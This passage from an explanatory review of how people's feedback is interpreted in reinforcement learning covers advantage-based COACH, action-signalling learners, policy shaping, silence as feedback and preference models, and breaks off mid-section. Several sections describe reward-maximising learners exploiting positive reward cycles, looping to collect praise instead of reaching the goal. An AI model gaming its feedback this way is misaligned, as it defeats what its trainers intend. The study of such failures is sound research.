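To test the idea, they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants first saw examples of a "bad" dog, which walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog, which avoided the green by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog, which took the shortest permitted route. Each participant was then told which kind of dog they had, supposedly as a result of earlier training.

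After every step the participant moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, "do nothing" at zero, and praise and treats on the other side. Everyone watched three walks from the same starting cell. The dog's behaviour in the first two depended on the participant's group, but in the third every dog took the "alright" route, whatever feedback it had received. The comparison uses the feedback on the first step of the third walk, where all participants were judging the same move from the same cell.

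| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Prediction if feedback is advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

The group whose dog had improved differed from both other groups (p < 0.01 for each), which did not differ reliably from each other. Individual scores varied widely, and the improving group's scores were only just distinguishable from zero. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

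This result is hard to reconcile with any reading that gives an action one fixed score, but advantage fits it only loosely. If a dog always takes the same step, that step has an advantage of zero, yet the unchanged dog received the lowest average score. Participants had seen the shorter route and may have judged the dog against it. The unchanged dog had also ignored two rounds of feedback, while the improved dog appeared to have followed it. An evaluator who disapproved of the detour itself but gave credit for responding to feedback would produce much the same pattern.

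### Three patterns from behaviour analysis

MacGlashan and colleagues also argue that advantage reproduces three patterns of feedback that behaviour analysts teach to trainers. The corridor shows all of them.

The first is differential feedback, which means responding more strongly to a bigger improvement. For the learner that moves at random, a correct step has an advantage of +1 at A, +3 at B and +5 at C, so the evaluator praises a correct step most strongly at C.

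Diminishing returns means praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. As the learner comes to take one action every time, V rises to that action's Q and the advantage shrinks to zero. Suppose the learner steps right with the same probability in every cell:

| Chance of stepping right | Advantage of right from B | Advantage of left from B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3 | −3 |
| 75% | +0.8 | −2.3 |
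| 90% | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| 100% | 0 | −2 |

By the time the learner is right three times in four, it gets much less praise for correct actions but still gets a clear penalty for mistakes.

Policy shaping means praising an imperfect action while it improves on the learner's current behaviour and punishing it once it is worse. To show this, the example needs a third move, so suppose the learner can also crawl from B to C, which loses 2 points instead of 1. The random learner's expected return is 0 from B and 4 from C, so its first crawl has an advantage of −2 + 4 − 0 = +2. An expert's expected return is 8 from B and 9 from C, so its advantage for crawling is −2 + 9 − 8 = −1.

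These patterns show that advantage would make sensible feedback. They are weaker evidence of how untrained people give feedback, because trainers have to be taught to use them.

### The best behaviour as the yardstick

The last row of the table, 0 and −2, is the optimal advantage A*. An evaluator who reported A* would give those two scores throughout training, however the learner behaved. The advantage over the learner's current behaviour equals A* only once the learner is an expert.

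Current advantage and optimal advantage (A*) can rank the same actions differently. If the shortest way to a goal crosses a narrow bridge that this learner usually falls off, the long way round has the higher current advantage, although an expert should take the bridge. An evaluator judging by current advantage would praise the detour until the learner's balance improved, while one judging by A* would object to it both before and after.

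In the dog experiment, A* predicts the same negative score in all three groups. This fits the feedback for the unchanged dog better than current advantage does, but not the feedback for the improved dog. People may well judge behaviour against a standard somewhere between what the learner usually does and what it ought to do. A* is also a leading candidate for what people report when they choose between segments.

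### Putting a person in place of the critic

If feedback does encode current advantage, a learner can use it directly, without first building a model of reward or value. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for doing this is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has an actor, which is a policy π with adjustable parameters θ, and a critic, which estimates values and calculates whether each step went better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the human evaluator.

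The derivation starts from the policy gradient, a standard result about how to change θ so as to raise the expected return ρ:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the learner visits state s, counting later visits for less, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely by the same total. Any amount subtracted equally from every Q in a state therefore cancels out. Subtracting V gives

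∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) A(s, a)

The learner can't add up all states and actions, but it samples them by acting. It takes its favourite actions more often, so the algorithm divides by π(s, a) to compensate. With human feedback f in place of the advantage, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose the chance of stepping right from B is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), with θ starting at 0 and α at 0.1. A score of +3 for a step right raises θ by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the chance rises from 50% to about 54%. A score of −3 for a step left has the same effect. Silence changes nothing, so a satisfied evaluator can stop.

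COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves, under two main assumptions. The learner must choose its actions at random according to its own policy, and the feedback must on average equal the current Q minus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. That amount need not be V, so a uniformly harsh evaluator does not prevent convergence, and the low scores for the unchanged dog are not necessarily a problem for COACH. Buttons that send only +1 and −1 are more of a problem, because they discard the size of the advantage. The evaluator also needs to know the learner's policy, and in practice has to guess it from the learner's behaviour.

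MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a simulated 40-cell grid, where the learner had to walk around a row of penalised cells. A program supplied three kinds of feedback, and they ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned the task | Could fail | Poor without traces, reasonable with them |
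| +1 for each correct move, with a bonus at the goal | Poor, because it avoided finishing | Best, by a little | Good |
| Current advantage | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

No people gave feedback here, so the comparison can show how much a wrong assumption harms learning, but it cannot show which assumption is right. The TAMER column may also not reflect how the original TAMER would perform when feedback changes, because the simplified version adds each score to a running total, whereas the original moves its prediction towards the latest score.

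### Late feedback and long behaviours

Like TAMER, Real-time COACH allows for the evaluator's reaction time. It credits each score to an action a fixed number of steps earlier and spreads some credit further back with an eligibility trace, a running record e of recent changes that would have made the learner's actions more likely:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. The researchers used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. They shifted feedback six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds. For scores of +1 and −1 they set λ to 0.95, so that an action's share of the credit halves in under half a second. For a separate +4 button they set λ to 0.9999, so that the credit takes almost four minutes to halve and the trainer could reward an entire performance.

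The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave feedback of +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons.

TAMER also unlearned a behaviour because of praise. The trainer had rewarded the robot for staying still with a rapid burst of presses, then rewarded it once more, but less strongly. This lowered TAMER's predicted reward for staying still below its prediction for moving forward, so the robot drove forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

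These results all came from one trainer, a co-author who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback. They show that COACH supports those strategies but provide little evidence about whether other people would adopt them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that act on raw images from Minecraft. Feedback is scarce and networks need many examples, so Deep COACH stores windows of up to ten steps, with a score at the end of each window, and learns from them repeatedly. It also keeps the network's action probabilities fairly even, so that a few scores can visibly change what the learner does.

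Two of the authors acted as trainers. With fewer than 100 scores and 10 to 15 minutes of training, Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. The original COACH, which used a simpler policy with the same image features, failed at both tasks. A neural-network version of TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling. The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback depended on the learner's policy. But feedback to the TAMER learner declined too, and fatigue could again explain both declines.

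Deep COACH departs from the theory behind it in two ways. It always takes its most likely action, although the theory calls for choosing actions randomly, because trainers found erratic behaviour hard to judge. It also reuses old scores, which is a more serious problem. If feedback measures improvement over the learner's policy at the time, an action that earned +3 in the first minute may deserve 0 by the tenth. The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the learner is to take the stored action, but not for changes in the score that action deserves.

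### What if the evaluator means something else?

A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of feedback a person will give, so an algorithm that works with several kinds would help. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* presents one, called E-COACH. It multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, and its eligibility trace doesn't decay within an episode. The original COACH omits γ, so it sums rewards as if γ were 1. It therefore chooses 4 points now and 10 one step later over 10 points now, even when γ is 0.5 and the 4 and 10 are together worth only 9.

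The paper presents convergence proofs for three kinds of feedback:

- With the task's own rewards, the trace passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so each action's total credit averages out to its Q. The learner then follows the ordinary policy gradient to a local optimum, or possibly to a saddle point, where progress can also stall.
- With current advantages, the trace also passes back feedback on later actions, but those advantages average to zero under the learner's own policy. They add noise without changing the direction of learning.
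- With a 1 for the action the evaluator wants and 0 for any other, the learner maximises the sum of those marks. The proof says that the target policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and that any deviation loses a term.

The third proof works only if the task never ends. In the corridor, these marks again reward looping between B and C. Once γ exceeds roughly 0.62, looping forever earns more than the single mark for finishing from C, so the policy that earns the most marks never reaches the goal. The proof also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the marks, but reaching a local optimum doesn't guarantee that.

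In the paper's simulation on a 100-cell grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well under all three kinds of feedback. That conflicts with the failure MacGlashan and colleagues saw when they gave Q-learning a point for each correct move. But in some tasks an agent gains nothing by moving in loops, so success on one grid doesn't establish the general claim.

The proof for advantage feedback is the more robust result, and it probably applies to the original COACH too. The paper's conclusion lists advantage among the kinds of feedback under which COACH may miss the optimum, but according to its detailed discussion, COACH should converge. An evaluator who reports advantage has already discounted the future, so leaving out γᵗ only changes how much weight early and late steps receive.

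### Later evidence on shifting standards

*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) does not compare TAMER and COACH in depth, partly because nobody had yet established which algorithm's kind of feedback people prefer to give. By 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treated it as established that trainers reward improvement over the learner's current competence, citing the 2017 experiment.

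An experiment with a real robot arm gives that view some independent support. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and asked them to push it back on course whenever they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the rest. The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and leave more of its errors uncorrected.

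The opposite happened. People failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's errors but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also made needless corrections in 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

Participants overall missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against the possibility that the incompetent robot's supervisors might have tired of pushing because it made three times as many errors. A more serious limit is that the experiment measured physical corrections, not praise. It supports the idea that people's standard depends on the learner, but it can't establish that they report the size of an improvement.

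Scores from live training also drift, though it is less clear why. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings that 50 people gave to learners in three video games and found that nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different times. They attribute this to rising expectations, for example when an evaluator rewards exploration early on and later wants results. But they don't test whether scores for a given behaviour fall as the learner improves, so their plots would look much the same if people were inconsistent for other reasons.

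To fix this, they compared only scores given within the same five seconds and trained on the resulting preferences. With the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests, this worked better than fitting the raw scores in all three games. It worked less well without the time limit, so scores seem more comparable over short periods. Across all 50 evaluators, however, the method did slightly worse than fitting raw scores in one game, which suggests that careless or noisy feedback matters as well as evaluators' changing standards.

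Other experiments on live teaching have found that evaluators track a learner's ability better than its improvement, and that their praise for correct actions decreases but does not stop. The second finding is especially hard to explain if feedback is strictly advantage, because an expert's correct step should then receive no praise.

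## Feedback as instruction about the correct action

If praise means "that was the right move", an expert's correct step deserves it as much as a beginner's. Ho and colleagues use the term "action-signalling" for using reward and punishment to show whether an action was correct, and "target policy" for the behaviour the evaluator wants to teach. To test the idea, they specified two kinds of learner and asked which kind people's feedback could teach.

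### Two learners in the same loop

The reward-maximising learner works like Q-learning, with the evaluator's scores as its rewards.

The action-signalling learner treats each score as evidence about the target policy, which it calls π*. It starts with a prior probability for every policy the evaluator might be teaching and revises these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence:

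P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. It then takes the action most likely to be correct in its current state.

To use this rule, the learner has to assume how likely each score is after a correct action and after an incorrect one. For scores f between −1 and +1, Ho and colleagues used

P(f | correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βf))

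P(f | incorrect) = 1 / (1 + exp(βf))

with β set to 2. Dividing the first by the second gives exp(2f), so each score multiplies the odds that the action is correct by that amount. A score of zero changes nothing.

Suppose again that the evaluator in the corridor gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, and that the learner begins with even odds in every cell. The learner makes a loop, stepping left from C to B and then right again to C. The −0.5 multiplies the odds that left is correct at C by about 0.37, which raises the probability that right is correct there to 73%. The +1 multiplies the odds that right is correct at B by 7.4, which raises that probability to 88%. After a second round trip, the probabilities are 88% at C and 98% at B. A reward maximiser gains half a point from every round trip and so has a reason to continue, while for the action-signalling learner each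 one only raises the probability that stepping right, towards the goal, is correct.

Ho and colleagues prove that a reward maximiser cannot learn the target policy from any fixed feedback scheme that contains a positive reward cycle. They count a loop as a positive reward cycle only if it earns more than the target behaviour would, given the learner's discount factor and time limit.

### Training a dog to stay out of the garden

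The experiments used a virtual dog on a square of nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden it must avoid. An evaluator can easily create a loop with a positive total reward in this task. If the dog walks up, up, right, down, down and left, it returns to the start after three correct steps, two steps in the garden and one step out of it. An evaluator who praises correct steps and leaving the garden will reward four of those six moves.

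In experiment 1a, 39 people each rated 24 moves, which covered every possible step on the board. A different dog made each move, so that people would judge it on its own. They rated the moves on a slider from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to treats (+1). The six-step loop earned an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people produced at least one positive reward cycle.

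To identify these cycles, the researchers supplemented their own numerical scale with participants' judgements. They asked participants whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of feedback to nothing, and 25 of the 39 thought that it would accept two scoldings to get two praises. A longer loop through the garden counted as a cycle only if the person's answers implied that the dog would want it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues identified only one person whose feedback followed a reward-maximising pattern.

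People taught in different ways, however. When the researchers grouped similar patterns of feedback, 15 people fitted action-signalling, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being in a permitted place, so they praised steps along the path in either direction and punished steps into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

The permitted-place strategy is a problem for both theories. A reward maximiser trained this way would walk up and down the path for ever, and an action-signalling learner would be stuck, because equal praise for stepping forward and stepping back doesn't show which is correct. Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain most of it, since only five of the 16 people failed to mention the house when they described the task beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on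 the path" as a first lesson, or may have expected the dog to recognise types of tile. Their feedback might also fit a value reading, because a dog that turns back on the path can still reach the house and so loses little. But the design may have encouraged the strategy, since people who see each dog take a single step have less reason to care about direction.

Another worry is that the scale mixed treats and shocks, which seem like incentives, with praise and scolding, which seem like messages. Experiment 1b separated them by giving half of the 80 participants only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half only mild and strong versions of scolding and praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second, so people seem to have used treats much as they used praise.

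### When the dog improves

An evaluator might praise the dog generously at first and withdraw the praise once it has learned, which would eventually remove the loop. In experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script in which it improved regardless of feedback. It walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, then went round the six-step loop on day eight. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

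Experiment 2b, with 41 participants, allowed more time for praise to fade by having the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average fell to +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Praise for the correct steps before the house declined steadily but was still above 0.4 on the day of the loop.

This is weaker evidence for instruction than experiment 1. Feedback that strictly labels the correct action should not fade at all, and by the end the researchers' chosen loop no longer clearly gave a net positive reward. Ho and colleagues reply that other loops may still have given one, and that an evaluator trying to remove the incentive could easily have made the total negative. According to the earlier account, some people may have been weaning the dog off rewards, a habit the model doesn't include.

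The same experiments are also relevant to the advantage reading. After each day, people rated the dog's ability and its improvement. Their ability ratings were accurate, with an average correlation of 0.95 with the dog's true ability in experiment 2a, but their improvement ratings were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. People can evidently judge how good a learner is, and an evaluator needs to know this to report advantage.

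### Teaching learners that respond

In experiment 3, people taught real learning algorithms instead of scripted dogs, which can't exploit praise. Participants could see a reward maximiser turn back from the house to collect more praise. There were three studies with 180 participants each, and each participant taught one of six learners for ten days of up to ten steps.

Four learners maximised reward. Two learned by trial and error, and two were given the layout of the board and planned ahead. In each pair, one learner started with optimistic estimates for untried moves and the other with neutral estimates. The remaining two learners inferred the target policy. One began by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, and the other considered only the 398 that would be best for some assignment of good, bad and neutral tiles.

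People taught all six learners to stay on the path, but could reliably teach only the action-signalling ones to go into the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth for more praise. The better they were at maximising reward, the worse they generally did at the task, because they found these loops sooner.

People who understood what was happening could have cut their praise for the steps along the path, but participants cut it no more for reward maximisers than for the other learners. In the first study, the planners received slightly more praise than the trial-and-error learners. The results were similar when the learners no longer made random moves, which might have hidden their intentions, and when the dog was replaced by a four-year-old child who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

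In simulations, a fixed scheme that punished steps into the garden and steps backwards, and gave a large reward only at the house, taught all six learners, including the reward maximisers. A scheme that praised each correct step worked mainly for the two action-signalling learners.

The failure to adapt seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiment, where most people who taught far-sighted robots turned to punishment. Training lasted up to 300 steps in the maze and 100 for the dog, so people in the maze experiment may have had more time to notice the problem.

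Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake, so a cycle may show that someone is bad at designing incentives rather than that they never meant to design any. The experiments establish that people's feedback is unsuitable for a learner that adds it up. They give less direct support to the view that people intend feedback as instruction, although continued praise for a learner that is visibly walking in circles counts in favour of that view.

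Experiment 3 also had no myopic learner like TAMER, which would have been immune to the loops. The success of the action-signalling learners therefore doesn't rule out that feedback encodes value. In most of these experiments, people praised correct steps slightly more the nearer they were to the house, by about 0.06 to 0.08 per step on a scale from −1 to +1, as would be expected if feedback encoded value. But the 15 action-signallers punished wrong steps, which fits instruction better.

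### Counting labels

The instruction reading leads to simple algorithms. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as labels on the policy, and never convert them into rewards. Their algorithm, Advise, keeps a running count Δ for each action in each state: the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. It also assumes a consistency C, the probability that a label matches the policy the evaluator has in mind. The probability that the action is correct is then

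C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, a single "right" puts the probability that the action is correct at 80%, and three put it at 98%. If a "wrong" follows those three, the probability drops to 94%. With C at 0.5, the labels are noise, and the probability stays at 50% regardless of how many there are. Ho and colleagues' update uses the same arithmetic, with a score of +1 counting as much as a label with a C of about 0.88. If the evaluator recognises only one correct action per state, Advise also counts labels on the other actions, so "wrong" for a step left is evidence for a step right.

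The learner also has its own experience of the task's rewards, and policy shaping combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose experience gives stepping right a 40% chance of being the best action, and the labels give it 80%. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for right and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for left. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give stepping right a 73% chance. A learner with few labels relies mostly on experience, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many points a "right" label is worth.

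Griffith and colleagues used small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger to compare Advise with three methods that first turn labels into numerical rewards. They varied how often feedback came and how reliable it was. Advise had the best average in six of eight tests. When every move received a correct label, its gain in Frogger was almost three times that of the next best method. But the teacher was a program that produced exactly the kind of labels Advise assumes, and the researchers gave Advise the labels' reliability. They had also tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse.

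In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the program, which knew a winning strategy, with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Learners scored higher with people's labels than with the program's on both boards, although the researchers had expected people to be worse teachers. On the board with lower scores, learners averaged 413 points with people's labels, 372 with the program's and 354 with none. The program had marked good moves as wrong whenever they differed from its own strategy, while people seem to have accepted several ways of winning.

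That result shows that the phrase "the correct action" can mislead, because a task may have several correct actions. It is also weak evidence about what people mean by spontaneous praise, since the keys were already defined as instruction. Like most of these algorithms, policy shaping assumes each label is about the action just performed, whereas many players in Sophie's Kitchen meant their feedback to guide the next one.

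In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the method to tasks where a learner rarely meets the same state twice and can't keep a separate count for each. A neural network estimates whether an action is correct from labels given in similar states. This version matched or beat the alternatives on average, though again only in simulation.

### What an evaluator means by silence

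Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Advise ignores silence, and in Ho and colleagues' model a score of zero leaves every probability unchanged. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) shows how much information an algorithm can lose by ignoring silence.

In their model the evaluator first judges whether the action matches the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The evaluator then decides whether to respond at all, staying silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems correct and μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. This gives

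P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The table uses values from one of their simulations, with ε set to 0.05. In each row, the learner starts with even odds that its action is correct.

| Evaluator's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance the action was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
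| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Praise raises the chance to 95% in all three cases. For an evaluator who mostly praises, silence is nearly as informative as a scolding.

Such evaluators are common. Loftin and colleagues counted 125 participants who usually responded to correct actions but not to wrong ones, 93 who usually responded to both, six who mainly punished and three who seldom responded to anything.

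A person's habits are rarely known beforehand, so one version of the algorithm infers them. Once explicit labels have made it fairly clear which action is correct in some situation, the algorithm can check how often the person stayed silent after correct and incorrect actions there. It then applies what it inferred about the person to other situations.

To test this, Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The rats came from twelve positions, and the dog had to run in one of four directions. A version with fixed assumptions about the evaluator's habits learned all twelve responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner like TAMER that ignored silence and 19% for one like Cobot that counted silence as zero. In a second study, with dog trainers only, the version that inferred people's habits succeeded in 50% of sessions and the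 fixed version in 23%. The dog's moves had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so these differences come from how each algorithm interpreted individual labels and silences, not from loops.

A learner that misinterprets an evaluator's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. In a simulated grid, one learner expected an evaluator who mostly punished but got one who mostly praised. It took the silence after each mistake as approval and failed in most runs.

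Loftin and colleagues' model assumes that a person's habits stay fixed, which may be its weakest point. Cobot's users went quiet after months, and praise for the dog faded once it had mastered the path. If a learner had inferred that someone mostly gives praise, and that person later fell silent out of satisfaction, the learner would treat the silence as disapproval.

### Why a learner might prefer a message

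In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that feedback is more useful to a learner as communication than as reward. One of their examples is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares to get praise, she has no reason to continue once he stops, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she can carry on without him and may later discover that it helps her make friends.

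A learner who treats feedback as a message can also infer more from it. Suppose a mother punishes her toddler for climbing on a chair next to a kitchen counter with a shiny knife on it. A child who considers why she did this can infer that climbing on the counter and touching the knife are also bad ideas, because the three actions form a plan. A learner that only associates punishment with the surroundings has no reason to associate it with the knife rather than the refrigerator.

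The point about praise ending is weaker for machines. It applies to a learner that counts silence as zero, but TAMER and COACH ignore silence, so they would keep what they had learned. Also, much of the paper's evidence on children comes from imitation studies, which show that children can work out an adult's goals but not that they do so when praised.

In the 2017 argument, feedback is also about an action's value, while in the 2019 model it only marks the action as correct or incorrect. The two therefore differ on how to interpret feedback about an action that is only slightly worse than the best one.

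Research on punishment between people supports the broader claim that feedback carries a message. In four experiments described in *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), people expected a costless punishment to work as well as a costly one if it communicated something, and in some situations they preferred the costless one. They looked for the message in a punishment and expected learning to depend on how easy that message was to infer. The journal version, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), concludes that people respond to punishment as a signal to interpret. Much of this evidence concerns what people expect punishment to do, which may differ from how well it teaches.

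If punishment is a message, its meaning depends on what the recipient believes about the sender. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, modelled what onlookers infer when an authority punishes someone. They found that people reasoning rationally can draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment, with some learning a norm and others losing faith in the authority. The learners in this section avoid that problem only because their designers built in the assumption that the evaluator is trustworthy.

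### Is "correct" or "incorrect" enough?

A later experiment suggests that people's messages contain more than a verdict on one action. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 people to guide a learner to one target among 64 objects, which differed in six features such as shape, colour and pattern. The learner was a program. On its third try it chose an object with the target's shape and colour. On its fourth it again matched two features, but which two depended on the group:

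| Features matched on the fourth try | Average feedback (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Shape (matched twice before) and one new feature | −0.27 |
| Colour (matched once before) and one new feature | −0.93 |
| Two new features | −1.32 |

All three choices were wrong and equally far from the target, so feedback that marked only correctness or closeness would have been the same for each. Sarin and Cushman think people were trying to establish common ground by making sure the learner kept what it had already got right before it moved on. An evaluator who simply dislikes seeing progress abandoned would give much the same scores. On either account, feedback depends on what the learner did earlier, as it did for MacGlashan and colleagues' dog, and a model that uses only the latest action will miss some of the information in the feedback. The negative average scores do fit the instruction reading, since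 every choice was incorrect.

Ho and colleagues' task favoured instruction because people were told exactly which route the dog should take, and it had only four steps, so they could easily mark each one right or wrong. Christiano and colleagues' evaluators could recognise a good backflip but probably couldn't have said which joint the robot should move next, which would leave them with no correct action to signal. Instruction is more plausible when evaluators have a definite target, which written labelling guidelines can sometimes supply.

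An instruction also omits how bad a mistake is. A step left in the corridor loses two points and a step off a staircase could wreck the robot, but both are labelled "wrong". Severity matters when the correct action is unavailable and the learner must choose between two errors, or when it must decide how much effort to put into avoiding one. People do try to convey severity. In experiment 1a they used the whole slider, and 79% of their responses were close to one of its five labelled points.

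Advise and the algorithms from Loftin and colleagues can't use the strength of feedback, because they accept only two kinds of label. Ho and colleagues' model treats strength as a sign of certainty. In their model, a scolding lowers the chance that an action was correct from 50% to 27%, and a shock lowers it from 50% to 12%. A learner built this way would treat a shock as a sign that the evaluator was more certain, when the evaluator may have meant that the mistake was more dangerous.

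One remedy is for the learner to infer a goal rather than a separate correct action for each state. In their simulated grid, Loftin and colleagues gave the learner 48 possible destinations and four rules about which obstacles to avoid, making 192 combinations. Each feedback label changed the probability of a whole route, so the learner could use that label in places where it had received no feedback. A learner that has inferred the destination can also plan a detour when its usual route is blocked.

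This works only if the designer has listed the right kinds of goal. Ho and colleagues' learner with 398 candidate policies was slower to teach than the one with 2,592, because it initially treated praise for steps along the path as evidence that people wanted the dog to be on the path for its own sake. That assumption may have been reasonable for the 16 people who rewarded the dog for being in permitted places.

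## Preferences between segments: summed reward or regret

An evaluator who picks the better of two clips doesn't need a consistent scoring scale or a definite idea of the correct action. Another reason Christiano and colleagues gave up live scoring was that their learners needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. They fitted a reward function to people's choices and used it to score everything else, so people judged less than 1% of what the learners did.

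They fitted the function to comparisons rather than scores because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also tried both kinds of feedback with a program in place of the person. For simulated robots, learning which of two clips had more reward worked much better than learning each clip's exact total, probably because the totals varied so widely. In Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind was consistently better.

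Clips also worked better than still frames. On the robot tasks, a comparison of two clips taught the learner more than a comparison of two frames, and people needed time to understand a situation even when they saw very little of it. But a clip shows only part of a longer behaviour, and people can often guess what comes next, so the designer has to decide whether to assume that their choices reflect those guesses.

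### Two preference models

Christiano and colleagues assumed that they don't. In their model, people tend to choose the segment with more reward inside it, its partial return. For a segment σ of n steps,

partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

The same logistic formula as before converts the difference between two partial returns into a preference probability. Nothing before or after the segment counts. This matters more because the clips used by Christiano and colleagues usually began in different states. For example, a robot may start beside its goal in one clip and on the far side of the room in the other. Wilson and colleagues avoided such differences in an earlier method by assuming that they could restart a task from any state. Christiano and colleagues couldn't do that, and acknowledged that different starting points make people's choices harder to interpret.

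In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret of a single step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The regret of a segment is the total over its steps:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

Less regret is better, so the score that goes into the logistic formula is negated regret.

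Regret has a simpler form when chance plays no part in the task. The Q* of a step is then its reward plus the V* of the next state, leaving out discounting. For a segment that goes from s₀ through s₁ to s₂,

regret = [V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)]

The two V*(s₁) terms cancel. In a longer segment every value between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

regret = start value − (partial return + end value)

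The start value is the most the learner could have obtained from where it began. The part in brackets is what it collected plus the most it can still obtain. Regret with its sign reversed is the change in expected return over the segment. Partial return is one of regret's three terms, so the older model in effect ignores the other two.

### Where the models disagree

The corridor's optimal state values are 7 at A, 8 at B and 9 at C. In the second segment below, the learner steps left from B and then walks into the wall.

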